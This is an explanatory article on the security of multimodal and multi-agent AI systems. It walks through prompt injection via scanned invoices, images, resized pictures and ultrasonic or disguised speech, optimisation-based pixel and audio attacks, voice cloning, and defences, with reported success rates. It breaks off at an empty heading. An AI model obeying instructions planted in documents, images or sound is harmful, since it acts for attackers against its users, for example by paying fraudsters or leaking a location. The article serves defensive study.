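# Security of Multimodal and Multi-Agent AI Systems

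## How AI systems moved from text to several modalities and several agents

Multimodal AI systems take in or produce images, sound, video or screenshots as well as text. Multi-agent AI systems divide a job among several programs, each running a language model, whose outputs can affect one another. A single product can be both. These systems have security problems that text chatbots lacked or had in a milder form. Some come from the new designs and others are old weaknesses of language models that appear in a new setting, and distinguishing the two takes care.

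Multimodal and multi-agent systems are both built on the large language model (LLM), a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Most people first used an LLM through a chatbot, where they typed a question and the model produced an answer piece by piece. Because the model could only produce text, tricking it into a bad answer usually caused harm only if a person read the answer and acted on it.

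Developers then let models take pictures, recordings and screenshots as input and gave them tools. Tools are functions, such as a web search or an email client, that the surrounding software runs whenever the model's output contains a request in an agreed format. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on their results. A computer-use agent operates a graphical interface this way, receiving screenshots and returning clicks and keystrokes.

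Developers then connected agents to each other. Usually, an orchestrator agent plans the task, hands parts of it to sub-agents and assembles what they return. Agents have also become able to handle long jobs. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, cites a benchmark of long tasks by the research organisation METR, which put Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what the benchmark could measure.

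### The parts of an agent system

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent runs in a loop. At step t the agent has a history h(t), which begins with the task. Its model picks an action a(t) = π(h(t)), the environment returns an observation o(t), and the software appends both to the history, so that h(t+1) = f(h(t), a(t), o(t)). Most security problems in agents arise because this history mixes the user's request with whatever the tools return, and the next action depends on all of it.

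A history has a limited length and normally ends with the task. To keep more information, or to keep it for longer, developers add a store outside the model. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, distinguishes short-term memory, which holds intermediate steps, from long-term memory, which keeps facts and experience in a database for later retrieval. Memory is one of four modules around the model, along with planning, tool use and collaboration. Retrieved memories go into the history like any other text.

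Here, "orchestrator" always means a separate agent that directs others. Some writers use the word for the decision-making part of a single agent.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, requires a multi-agent system to have at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. Running several models or giving one model several roles is not enough to meet this definition. Two participants may run on the same model, but a pipeline that drafts, criticises and verifies an answer does not qualify if all of its steps stay within one participant.

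Multi-agent systems also differ in how their agents are connected. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements. In the independent arrangement, agents work alone and the system merges their results. Centralised agents report to an orchestrator, while decentralised agents exchange messages as peers. Hybrid systems combine an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents.

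### How an image or a sound reaches a language model

An LLM processes text as a sequence of vectors. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each vector is a long list of numbers set during training. Any data that can be converted into vectors of the right length can therefore be included in the same sequence as the text.

Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, sort the methods into three groups. The oldest is delegated perception, in which a separate tool turns a picture or recording into text and the language model receives only that text. Optical character recognition and speech transcription both work this way. The conversion loses information, since a transcript drops the tone of voice and a caption leaves out most of the picture.

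In late fusion, a separate network called the encoder turns the image or sound into vectors without first describing it in words, and a further trained component maps those vectors into the space the model uses for words. An image encoder commonly divides the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each, and an audio encoder does much the same with short slices of sound. In early fusion, the third method, developers train one model on several modalities from the start, so that it can relate a word to a region of an image throughout its computation. Mokaria and colleagues judge late fusion lighter and faster and early fusion better at fine detail. They also find that systems that fuse modalities generally outperform those that use language as an intermediary.

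Fusion improves performance but makes the system harder to supervise. Delegated perception produces text that a filter can scan and an auditor can read afterwards. With either kind of fusion, there is no such text unless someone makes a transcript separately, and that transcript may differ from what the model took from the image. A filter that checks only written input will miss an instruction hidden in a picture or a recording.

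### How far the shift has gone

Computer-use agents improved quickly on short tasks. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks based on an earlier benchmark whose median task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder test from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 workflows that take a median of about 1.6 hours. In its best configuration, the same model completed 20.6% of them, with a partial-credit score of 54.8%.

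One of these workflows is an expense claim. The agent has to extract the right amount from messy receipts, trace an order through an email account and a bank site, notice a new email that changes the task halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Agents failed such tasks because they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived late, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped verification, and seldom because they used the mouse poorly. In software that pays bills, these errors would lose money even without an attacker.

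*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that the scaling of agents increased at large companies but not at smaller ones. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Chatbots remained the most widely scaled tool, at 47% of respondents. The survey counts any system that plans and carries out several steps on its own as an agent, so its figures don't separate single agents from multi-agent systems.

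In September 2026, Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any given time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This count, which comes from the company itself, similarly does not show how many of the agents exchange anything, and agents that never affect each other are separate single-agent systems.

Agent use is also concentrated in software development. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which software engineering made up nearly half of all agent tool calls through the company's public interface. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits, or recorded changes to code, on the software platform GitHub.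 Much of the evidence about agents is therefore about coding agents and may not apply to other uses, such as accounting.

### When one agent is enough

If a single agent does the job as well, a team adds messages, copies of data and places to attack without improving the result. Whether teams perform better therefore matters for security, but it is hard to judge because a team also uses more computation. K agents that exchange messages for T rounds make about K × T model calls where a single agent makes one, so a team's higher score may reflect only the extra calls.

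Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two effects with an accounting identity. Let p(A) be the accuracy of the team, p(G) that of one ordinary pass by a single agent, and f the best accuracy that non-communicating methods can reach on the team's budget. Then

p(A) − p(G) = [p(A) − f] + [f − p(G)].

The first bracket is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of using more resources. Nobody can observe f itself, but any non-communicating method that uses fewer resources gives a lower bound on it. The simplest such method samples several answers from one model and takes the most common.

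He applies this to results that Choi and colleagues published on debate, in which five agents answer, read each other's answers and revise. Over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single run averaged 67.0% and debate 71.5%, an apparent gain. A plain vote among the five first-round answers, before any agent had read another's, averaged 74.7%. On these tests the discussion made the result worse. The debate was also far dearer. If each agent sees only its peers' latest messages, the run costs as many tokens as

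k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate samples, where r is the share of a sample's tokens that belongs to the answer and not the prompt. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k comes to 20. Across nine published studies, teams had beaten a single pass in 123 comparisons that also reported a sampled baseline, and in 53 of these the advantage vanished against that baseline.

This is expected in theory because when every agent receives the same material, their messages cannot contain information about the right answer that the material lacked. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from the same principle, the data processing inequality, that a single agent making perfect use of its context is more efficient for a given number of reasoning tokens. In their tests on three model families, single agents matched or beat teams on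 questions that require chaining several facts. They also predict that teams catch up when a single agent stops using a long context well or when the team uses more compute.

Communication can add information if the agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each know one random bit, and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd. No single agent or pair has any information about the answer, but all three together can determine it. Actual models may not manage to pool evidence this way. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with divided evidence, debate beat a pool of samples that used less compute, but still scored below random guessing among four choices.

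Most of these comparisons use questions with fixed answers, but Kim and colleagues tested agents on tasks that require action, using 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. A centralised team performed 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits readily into parts. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team performed 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent exceeded about 45% accuracy, and coordination overhead hurt performance on tasks involving many tools. The 45% figure is a rough guide because the study's statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, though the model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

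One agent is therefore the sensible default for sequential work, for tasks it already does well, and for tasks whose evidence fits in one context. Similar reasoning applies to modalities. A company whose suppliers all send structured electronic invoices doesn't need a model that accepts images, and can avoid any security exposure that such a model would add. A designer may still want several agents in order to separate the agent that handles strangers' documents from the one that can spend money. Accuracy tests do not measure this benefit, and how well the separation holds depends on what the first agent can get the second to do.

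### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to treat an attacker's content as instructions. It is indirect when the content arrives through material that the model processes for its user, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the tool to approve it, and the model may comply.

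His title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant only for data, such as a name, and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately so that the database never executes the data, whatever it contains.

An LLM has no equivalent. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the CV all enter as one sequence, from which the model computes the next token. Developers can mark where outside material begins and ends, and train the model to give instructions in some positions more weight than in others. But the marks are part of the input, and training only changes the probabilities of the model's outputs, so neither creates a separate channel in which text can only be data. David C concludes that there may never be a complete cure, though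 he does not call one impossible and accepts that marking and training make attacks harder.

Encoders also turn images and sound into vectors, which the model processes together with the developer's instructions. Nothing in the architecture ensures that the model treats a scanned page, for example, only as information and not as instructions to follow.

The harm an attacker can cause through a model depends on what the model can do. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that should not trust each other equally. A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that an attacker without that authority gets to act for them. The attacker only needs the deputy to accept a request, and does not have to steal a password or break into it. Ordinary software can guard against this by checking who a request is made for. David C calls LLMs "inherently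 confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the damage in advance. He passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

### An invoice system

Consider a company that uses four agents to pay its suppliers.

| Agent | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
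| Document agent | Scanned invoices | Report amounts, dates and account numbers |
| Voice agent | Phone calls from suppliers | Answer questions and pass on requests |
| Orchestrator | Reports from the other agents | Plan the work and assign tasks |
| Payments agent | Tasks from the orchestrator | Change suppliers' bank details and pay |

All four agents can consult a shared memory of notes about each supplier. Normally, a scan arrives, the document agent reports what the supplier wants, the orchestrator compares this with the order, and the payments agent pays. Sometimes a supplier phones to say that it has changed banks. The voice agent passes this on, and the orchestrator asks the payments agent to update the account.

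The obvious trust boundary is between the system and the outside world, since anybody can send a scan or make a phone call, and the first two agents therefore work on material from strangers. A less obvious boundary lies between the document agent and the orchestrator. The report comes from one of the company's own agents, but its contents came from outside, and a summary such as "supplier has new account" no longer shows who made the claim. A third boundary lies before the payments agent, which transfers money based on the text it receives.

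The payments agent is the likely deputy, because it can change a supplier's bank details and neither a fraudster nor the document agent can. The design formally follows Willison and Bista's rule, but if the orchestrator passes on a false claim from a scan as a routine task, the payments agent will act on it with its full authority. Limiting the document agent achieves little unless some restriction stays attached to the information as it passes between agents.

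### When an exposure is new

Even if the fraud succeeds in a multi-agent system, having several agents may not have contributed to it. To test whether it did, Yang and colleagues propose removing the relation between the agents that seems to matter, such as a message path or a shared memory, and checking whether the failure remains. They distinguish four results.

An inherited failure stays much the same whether or not the agents interact. Hidden text in a scan that makes the document agent report a false total will still do so when the other three agents are switched off. An amplified failure can also occur without the interaction, but the interaction makes it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more harmful. For example, the document agent might save a false account number to the shared memory, and the voice agent might then rely on it in every later call about that supplier.

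Other failures appear only when a system combines information from several sources. For example, an invoice might mention a change of account awaiting confirmation, and a caller might confirm a change without naming an account. Neither message alone meets the company's conditions for altering bank details, but an orchestrator that combines them may treat the conditions as met.

The fourth kind concerns a property that only a group can have. If the company adds three checking agents and requires two of them to approve each large payment, an attacker who controls two can decide the outcome. To test for this, the tester has to keep the vote and compare honest checkers with colluding ones, because removing the relation would leave a lone agent, with no majority to control.

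Yang and colleagues add that a change in accuracy or behaviour counts as a security failure only if it violates a stated protection. This distinction applies to another result from Kim and colleagues, who found that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised agents by a factor of 4.4. Those errors were accidental and occurred on benchmark tasks. The result makes it plausible that a planted falsehood would spread in a similar way, but the study did not test an attack.

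A tester's conclusion about the cause of a failure can also depend on what the tester removes. In the invoice fraud, cutting the path from the document agent to the orchestrator stops the theft, which shows that the attack used that path and makes the failure look like a product of interaction. Merging all four agents into one may not stop the theft, since the merged agent would process the same scan and could pay the same wrong account. The tester needs both comparisons to claim that dividing the work among several agents created the exposure.

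## Instructions hidden in images, documents and sound

A fraudster who targets the invoice system has to start with a scan or a phone call, because the company accepts these from strangers. Either can carry an instruction for the model along with the expected information. Some methods of planting the instruction need only a word processor, while others need a copy of a similar model, a lot of computation and advance knowledge of what the user will ask.

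### Readable text in a picture or a scanned page

In a typographic attack, the attacker puts an instruction in an image as ordinary text. On an invoice, it could be in small print under the payment terms. The attacker has to control what appears on the page and have some idea of what the agent can do, since an instruction to change bank details is useless against an agent that only files documents. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. A person who looked closely could usually find the text, but an automated process may run without anyone checking the image.

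*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that converts malicious text instructions into plain black-on-white images so that models will follow them less often. The idea was supported by a test in which six models received two conflicting harmless instructions, one typed and one in an image. The models followed the typed instruction between 2 and 300 times as often. They had no trouble reading the images, since they almost always followed an image instruction given on its own.

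The main tests covered ten models. In the DirectInject benchmark, the model answers questions about a document that also contains an instruction to call a tool, and the attack succeeds if the model issues the call. With seven fixed templates, drawn instructions never succeeded against the five Claude and GPT models. They succeeded in 7.1% of cases on Kimi-K2.6 and in 46.4% to 64.3% on the Gemini, Grok and Qwen models.

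Testing with fixed attack templates makes a model look more secure than it is, because a real attacker keeps trying. Zhang and colleagues therefore pooled attacks from a reinforcement-learning program, an LLM agent that revised its own attempts, and seven experts who worked for 144 hours in total. They replayed every attack against six models on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and counted a case as compromised if any attack worked.

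| Model | DirectInject, fixed attacks: typed | DirectInject, fixed attacks: drawn | Banking tasks, pooled attacks: typed | Banking tasks, pooled attacks: drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
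| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 46.4% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The pooled figures overstate the risk from any single attempt. But the figures for drawn text are probably too low, because the experimenters fixed the look of the image, whereas someone forging an invoice can choose the layout, the typeface and everything around the words. Zhang and colleagues did not study such attacks.

The preference for typed instructions seems to come from training. Before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to carry out requests, Qwen3.5-9B obeyed typed attacks in 2.4% of cases and drawn ones in none. Afterwards the rates were 69.0% and 4.8%. The researchers then trained three other models on harmless instructions drawn as images, and the success rate of drawn attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. A developer who teaches a model to take instructions from forms or screens may therefore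 unintentionally weaken its resistance to drawn attacks. That resistance is already incomplete in agents that work from screenshots. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) deceived such agents at rates of up to 51% on certain platforms.

These results seem to conflict with an older finding that images get past a model's safeguards more easily than text does, but that finding concerned jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants help that the model should refuse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusing harmful requests and following instructions are separate behaviours, and that both are weaker when the words are presented as an image. The advantage of images now looks doubtful even for jailbreaks. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models the same harmful requests in typed and drawn form, and the drawn requests did not consistently succeed more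 often.

### Pictures that instruct without words

An instruction can also be conveyed through symbols, as in a rebus, where pictures stand for words. On an invoice, an arrow from one bank's logo to another's, next to a new account number, could suggest a change of account without stating it. The attacker has to control the image and predict how the model will interpret it, which in practice means testing it on that model or a similar one. A model that is better at interpreting pictures is more likely to recover the instruction. Software that extracts text from the page would return the account number and perhaps the names of the banks, but no recognizable instruction.

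Pictures can also influence a model's decision without giving any instruction. Wang, Wang and colleagues combined 272 harmful requests with six styles of wording and five kinds of accompanying picture. Pictures related to the request made the models less likely to refuse, and pictures of authorisation documents and identity credentials had a particularly strong effect. Average attack success rates ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. The study gives designers a reason to test whether a picture of a signed approval would persuade a payments agent to pay, but it measured jailbreaks, so it does not show that this would happen.

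### Pixel changes found by optimisation

To software, an image is a long list of numbers, and each number in the model's output depends on them through a chain of arithmetic. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the probability of a given answer. They can then change all the pixels slightly in the helpful direction, recalculate, and repeat. The attack is the solution to a constrained optimisation problem:

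maximise over δ: Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, p, x + δ)

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original image, with each colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the perturbation, a list of the changes to those values. The user's prompt is p, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens the attacker wants the model to output. P is the probability that the model gives to token yᵢ after the prompt, the altered image and the earlier target tokens. The sum runs over i from 1 to T and equals the log-probability of the entire target output, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The model's parameters stay fixed. The expression ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the limit on it. A common choice is ε = 16/255, which means that no colour value moves by more than 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range.

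In this basic form, the attacker must control the image file and know both the model's parameters and the prompt. By 2023, researchers with full access to the models they attacked had hidden instructions in both images and sounds this way. More recent work has tried to do without that access.

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CrossMPI, an attack that changes only the image and tries to make the model answer a different question about a different picture. The attacker is assumed to know the user's prompt and the original image but to be unable to inspect the target model. In one set of tests, the goal was to make the model respond to any question about a photograph as if the user had asked which animal was in it and the photograph showed a sheep.

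The attacker tunes the image on an open model and adds a second goal to the one above. Besides making the target answer likely, the perturbation should bring the model's internal state close to what it would be if somebody had really asked the attacker's question about the attacker's picture:

minimise Σ ‖H_l(p, x + δ) − H_l(p*, x*)‖²

H_l stands for the numbers the model computes at layer l, and p* and x* stand for the attacker's question and picture. The sum runs over a few selected layers. Yang, Yang and colleagues chose layers in the middle of the model, where, according to their measurements, the question starts to affect how the model represents the picture. The choice of layers made little difference. Against one target, attacks tuned on middle layers succeeded in 90.16% of cases, compared with 89.20% for early layers and 87.25% for final ones.

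The tests covered six open models and 500 images from each of three datasets. On models other than the one used for tuning, the average success rate was 66.36%. An attack counted as a success if the model answered the attacker's question, and no agent called a tool or took any other action. The attack is also restricted because the attacker must know the prompt in advance, although a company that runs the same prompt on every invoice comes close to meeting that condition.

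*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes CrossInject, an attack that alters three inputs together. The attacker writes an instruction into a document or web page that the agent consults. The attacker then uses a text-to-image model to illustrate the instruction, and an optimiser changes the user's photograph so that four public image encoders give both images similar vectors. Finally, the attacker adds text to the user's command, having tuned that text on an open language model to make the agent more likely to follow the injected instruction.

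The CrossInject attacks targeted an agent that suggests recipes from photographs of ingredients and one that writes poems about landscapes, each running on either Qwen2-VL or Phi-3.5-vision. They tried to divert the agents to unrelated tasks. When the instruction was in a local document, CrossInject got the agents to classify the sentiment of a sentence in 84% to 97% of cases, compared with 25% to 76% when the attacker wrote the instruction without the other changes. It got them to edit a text in only 25% to 66% of cases.

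The image contributed to this result but was not enough on its own. Without the image perturbation, success at the sentiment task fell by 6 to 28 percentage points, while an older attack that relied entirely on a perturbed image scored 0% throughout. In a small physical test, a model vehicle with a driving assistant received an order to drive past a stop sign. It did so in 4 of 10 runs with the order alone and in 9 of 10 with the full attack, which included a patch on the sign.

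An attacker who can edit the user's command is in effect the user, trying to get an agent to exceed its role. A supplier who sends an invoice cannot edit that command, so CrossInject is better evidence of how inputs reinforce each other than of what an outsider could achieve with a scanned document.

A model may also produce the attacker's text without the intended action following. *AgentHijack* (2026) tested an optimised visual patch in 600 trials on five models for computer-use agents. The model produced the target text in 84.5% of trials, the surrounding software accepted it as a valid action in 47.0%, and the intended change to the computer followed in 20.3%. One model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, produced the target text every time but never carried out the action. A success rate based on text alone, like CrossMPI's, could fall similarly if the model were part of an agent.

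### Why a tuned attack may fail on another model

The provider of a closed model keeps its parameters private, so outsiders cannot calculate which pixel changes would produce the output they want. Attackers usually tune the image on open models instead, but the result often fails to transfer to the closed one. The optimiser keeps any change that makes the target output more likely in the open model, and many of these changes exploit details of that model, such as how it divides the picture, which features its encoder has learned, and how it converts those features into the space used for words. Another model may recognise the same objects in the picture but respond differently to the faint pattern added to it. Readable text avoids this problem because every capable multimodal model can read it.

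CrossMPI's attack succeeded more often when the target model was similar to the one used to tune the images. When the two were the same model, success reached 99.24%. Averaged over the three datasets, success was about 75% on the five older targets and 21% on Qwen2.5-VL, the most recent of the six. The 21% came from images tuned on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL. On one dataset, images tuned on Qwen2-VL succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL in 20.59% of cases, compared with 9% to 11% for images tuned on three unrelated models.

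The published averages also favour the attacker, because they use the source model that worked best against each target. An attacker who could not test images on the target would have to guess which source model to use. But anyone with an ordinary account can test images on most commercial models, so a patient attacker can find out which one works best.

Attackers can make an attack more likely to work on other models. CrossInject tunes against several encoders at once to find changes that work on all of them. CrossMPI also tunes over rotated, rescaled, blurred and otherwise altered copies of the image, and penalises the fine-grained noise that is most likely to be specific to one model.

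The provider can still destroy the pattern by processing the image. On one dataset, saving the images with JPEG compression cut CrossMPI's success rate from at least 90% to below 13% on every model tested, and combining the model's answers over randomly masked copies of each image cut it to below 1%. The alterations used to tune CrossMPI did not include compression, but an attacker who expected it could add it, so these reductions may not hold against an adaptive attack. Blurring the image reduced CrossInject's success rate by only 2.8 points on average, which is unsurprising because the document still contains the instruction in plain words.

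In their main experiments, both groups attacked open models without giving the attacker access to their parameters. This is a reasonable imitation of a closed model, but it leaves out the provider's filters and image processing. The poor transfer to Qwen2.5-VL makes it risky to assume that the same images would work on a current commercial system.

### When resizing changes the picture

Software often shrinks a large image before passing it to the encoder. Suppose it reduces a picture of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who sets only those pixels, about 6% of the original, can make the small image show anything, such as a line of text. A person who opens the original sees an ordinary page with faint specks.

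Let R be the resizing routine, x the original image, and t the picture that the attacker wants the model to receive. The attacker looks for a small change δ such that R(x + δ) is close to t. Many routines average neighbouring pixels instead of discarding them, which forces the attacker to alter more of the image and makes the changes easier to notice. The attacker has to control the full-size file and know or guess the routine and the final dimensions, but doesn't need the model's parameters. Once the image has been shrunk, this is a typographic attack, and it can work on any model that can read text and receives images through the same resizing routine.

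A simple precaution is to show the user the image the model will actually receive. The system can also refuse images that are too large to process without shrinking. Neither step helps if no person looks at the image, and in that case the attacker doesn't need to disguise the text.

Documents can produce a similar mismatch without any image processing. A PDF may contain a layer of text as well as a picture of each page, and the two need not match. If the document agent extracts the text layer and a clerk later checks the page by eye, they may read different things in the same invoice.

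### Speech and added sound

A microphone picks up everything near it, so an attacker can reach a voice agent without sending a file or making a call. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied an attacker who plays a command while the user is talking to an agent. The microphone then records roughly

m(t) = u(t) + λa(t),

where u(t) is the user's speech at time t, a(t) is the attacker's sound and λ is its relative strength. The attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters or the developer's instructions to it, and cannot control what the user says or time the command exactly. They do have to get a loudspeaker within range.

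Liu and colleagues compared ten ways to disguise a spoken command. Some use frequencies that people cannot hear. In one of these, the attacker puts the command on an ultrasonic signal, and imperfections in the microphone turn it back into ordinary speech for the model. Others distort the command until it resembles noise. A third group keeps the speech audible but makes it hard for the user to follow, for example by speeding it up or using a foreign language. The attacker also makes the command louder where the disguise allows, and opens it with words that imitate a system notice.

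Eleven audio models received these mixtures in a test environment with more than 50 simulated tools, and another language model helped judge whether each had followed the attacker's instructions. The average success rate was 49.37%, but it varied by disguise from 5.77% for whispering to 81.55% for the ultrasonic signal.

Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker most often, in 69.10% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, in 26.95%. Without any attack, however, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of the users' instructions, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that misses so many of its users' instructions will also miss many of an attacker's, so Flash-Lite's lower figure is not a sign of better security.

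The attacks also reduced the share of users' instructions that the models carried out correctly, from about 76% to 25% across all models. A victim would therefore often have reason to be suspicious even if they had heard nothing odd.

The attacks also worked through real loudspeakers. At half a metre, the average success rate was 69% from directly in front of the device and 28% from the side. In a trial with 20 volunteers and a commercial phone, ultrasonic attacks succeeded about 60% of the time and few people noticed them. The ultrasonic attacks required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, which would be conspicuous in most offices. Attacks using foreign-language speech need only an ordinary speaker, and in a few individual trials they worked from as far away as five metres. In one demonstration, the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker.

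Attackers can also compute changes to sound, much as they do with pixels. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) altered only the audio track given to four models that process sound, video and text together, and reached success rates of up to 96%. The strongest attacks were aimed at the audio encoder. The attacks were untargeted, meaning that the researchers tried to make the models fail without choosing what they would output, so the results show that altered audio can sabotage a model, but not that it can deliver instructions.

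The changes were also not necessarily subtle. The limits under which Hussain and colleagues describe the distortion as low include a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, at which the added sound has as much energy as the original. As with images, attacks seldom transferred between models or encoders. A fraudster who phones the invoice system would therefore gain little from *SoundBreak* without a copy of the system's audio encoder, but would not need one to attack with intelligible speech.

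### Does transcribing everything help?

Schneider (2026) warns in *Multimodal prompt injection* that text filters miss instructions in pictures and recordings. The natural defense is to transcribe every image and recording first, so the filter can check the text. How much this helps depends on whether the model still receives the originals.

If the model receives the original input and only the filter uses the transcript, the transcript may differ from what the model took from the input. A rebus produces an innocent transcript, and so does an image whose instructions appear only after resizing, if the transcription software works from the full-size version. For computed perturbations, *SoundBreak* reports that speech recognition systems reacted mainly to the strength of the distortion, and much less to the structure that made it effective against the main models. The paper does not test a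 filter, but its result suggests that a mild perturbation could mislead the agent and leave the transcript looking normal.

In older systems with delegated perception, the model receives only a transcript, which blocks some attacks. A pattern tuned to an image encoder has no effect on an agent that never receives the image. The attacker has to fool the transcription software instead, as early attacks on voice assistants did, and the attack has to produce actual words in the transcript.

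However, converting an image or recording to text preserves any instruction in readable or spoken words, and puts it in the form that models are most likely to follow. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference for sound as well as images. GPT-Audio-Mini followed typed attacks in 27.3% of cases and the same attacks as speech in 1.3%. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the figures were 50.5% and 15.8%. They converted text to speech, not speech to text, so they did not test transcription. If the difference holds in both directions, converting a scanned invoice to text could make a model more likely to follow an instruction on it.

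Transcription lets a filter check the words, so its benefit is limited by the quality of the filter. Zhang and colleagues tested three filters on typed attacks that had succeeded against undefended models in 71% to 88% of cases. One made almost no difference. Another, which blocks inputs it flags as suspicious, still let 59% to 70% of cases through. The best filter reduced the attacks' success rate to between 12.5% and 32.1% by rewriting the documents, but the models then answered fewer questions about them correctly.

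Transcription can also introduce errors. When Zhang and colleagues had coding agents read source code from images, the share of tasks solved fell by 9 to 10 percentage points for two of three models, because a single wrong character can make a fix fail. Similarly, one wrong digit in the account number on an invoice sends the payment to the wrong account.

Transcription can also lose the record of who said what. If a hidden loudspeaker plays speech while a user is talking, a plain transcript may run their words together. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a defence that separates the recording into two tracks and compares the voices before it transcribes the weaker track to check for meaningful speech. It blocks the input if all three checks point to a second speaker giving a command. This cut the success rate of ultrasonic attacks from 81.55% to 33.95%, and that of another high-frequency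 attack from 70.55% to 2.32%. However, the defence raises false alarms when other people are talking. It wrongly blocked none of 200 harmless instructions with station noise in the background, but 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with noise from a meeting.

Transcription is therefore useful when it replaces the original, when the system tracks the source of each passage, and when no later component treats the words as trustworthy merely because they are now text. The company in the example could go further and let the document agent pass on only an amount, a date and an account number. This would leave no field for an instruction, but the account number could still be false.

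### Cloned voices

Some attacks on voice agents contain no hidden instruction. For example, a caller uses software to imitate the voice of a supplier's accountant and asks the company to update the supplier's bank details. The real accountant might say the same words, so a filter that examines the content of the call can't detect the attack. The attack works because the voice agent accepts a familiar voice as proof of identity. The attacker needs a recording of the accountant and some knowledge of the business relationship, but no knowledge of the model.

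Speaker verification seems the obvious remedy. The software converts a stored recording and the new call into vectors e₁ and e₂ and computes their cosine similarity,

s = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖),

which approaches 1 as the vectors come to point in the same direction. If s exceeds a threshold, the software accepts the caller. But the purpose of a cloning program is to make the new recording similar to the old one. A high score shows that the two recordings resemble each other and leaves open how the second one came about. Liu and colleagues point to earlier work on voice spoofing as a reason not to treat speaker recognition as a security boundary. They also acknowledge that their own defence becomes less reliable if the attacker replays the user's voice or clones it well.

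That defence would not catch an impostor on the phone either, because it looks for a second person talking over the user, and the impostor is the only caller. Liu and colleagues also suggest asking the speaker to confirm a risky request in doubtful cases. This defeats the hidden loudspeaker, since a user whose phone suddenly asks whether to share their location can say no. But if the voice agent asks an impostor to confirm the new account number, the impostor will confirm it. The company has to check with the supplier by some means that the caller does not control, such as calling back on a number it already had on file. Until then, the voice agent should report only that somebody claiming to be the accountant has asked for the change.

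## Agents that read screens and click

If the company's bank offers only a website, the payments agent has to log in through a browser and fill in the payment form, which makes it a computer-use agent. The surrounding software takes a screenshot, and the model interprets it and chooses an action, such as a click at a certain point. The software performs the action and takes another screenshot, repeating the loop until the model outputs that the job is complete. An attacker can interfere with any of these steps, and some can fail without an attacker.

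### From screenshot to click

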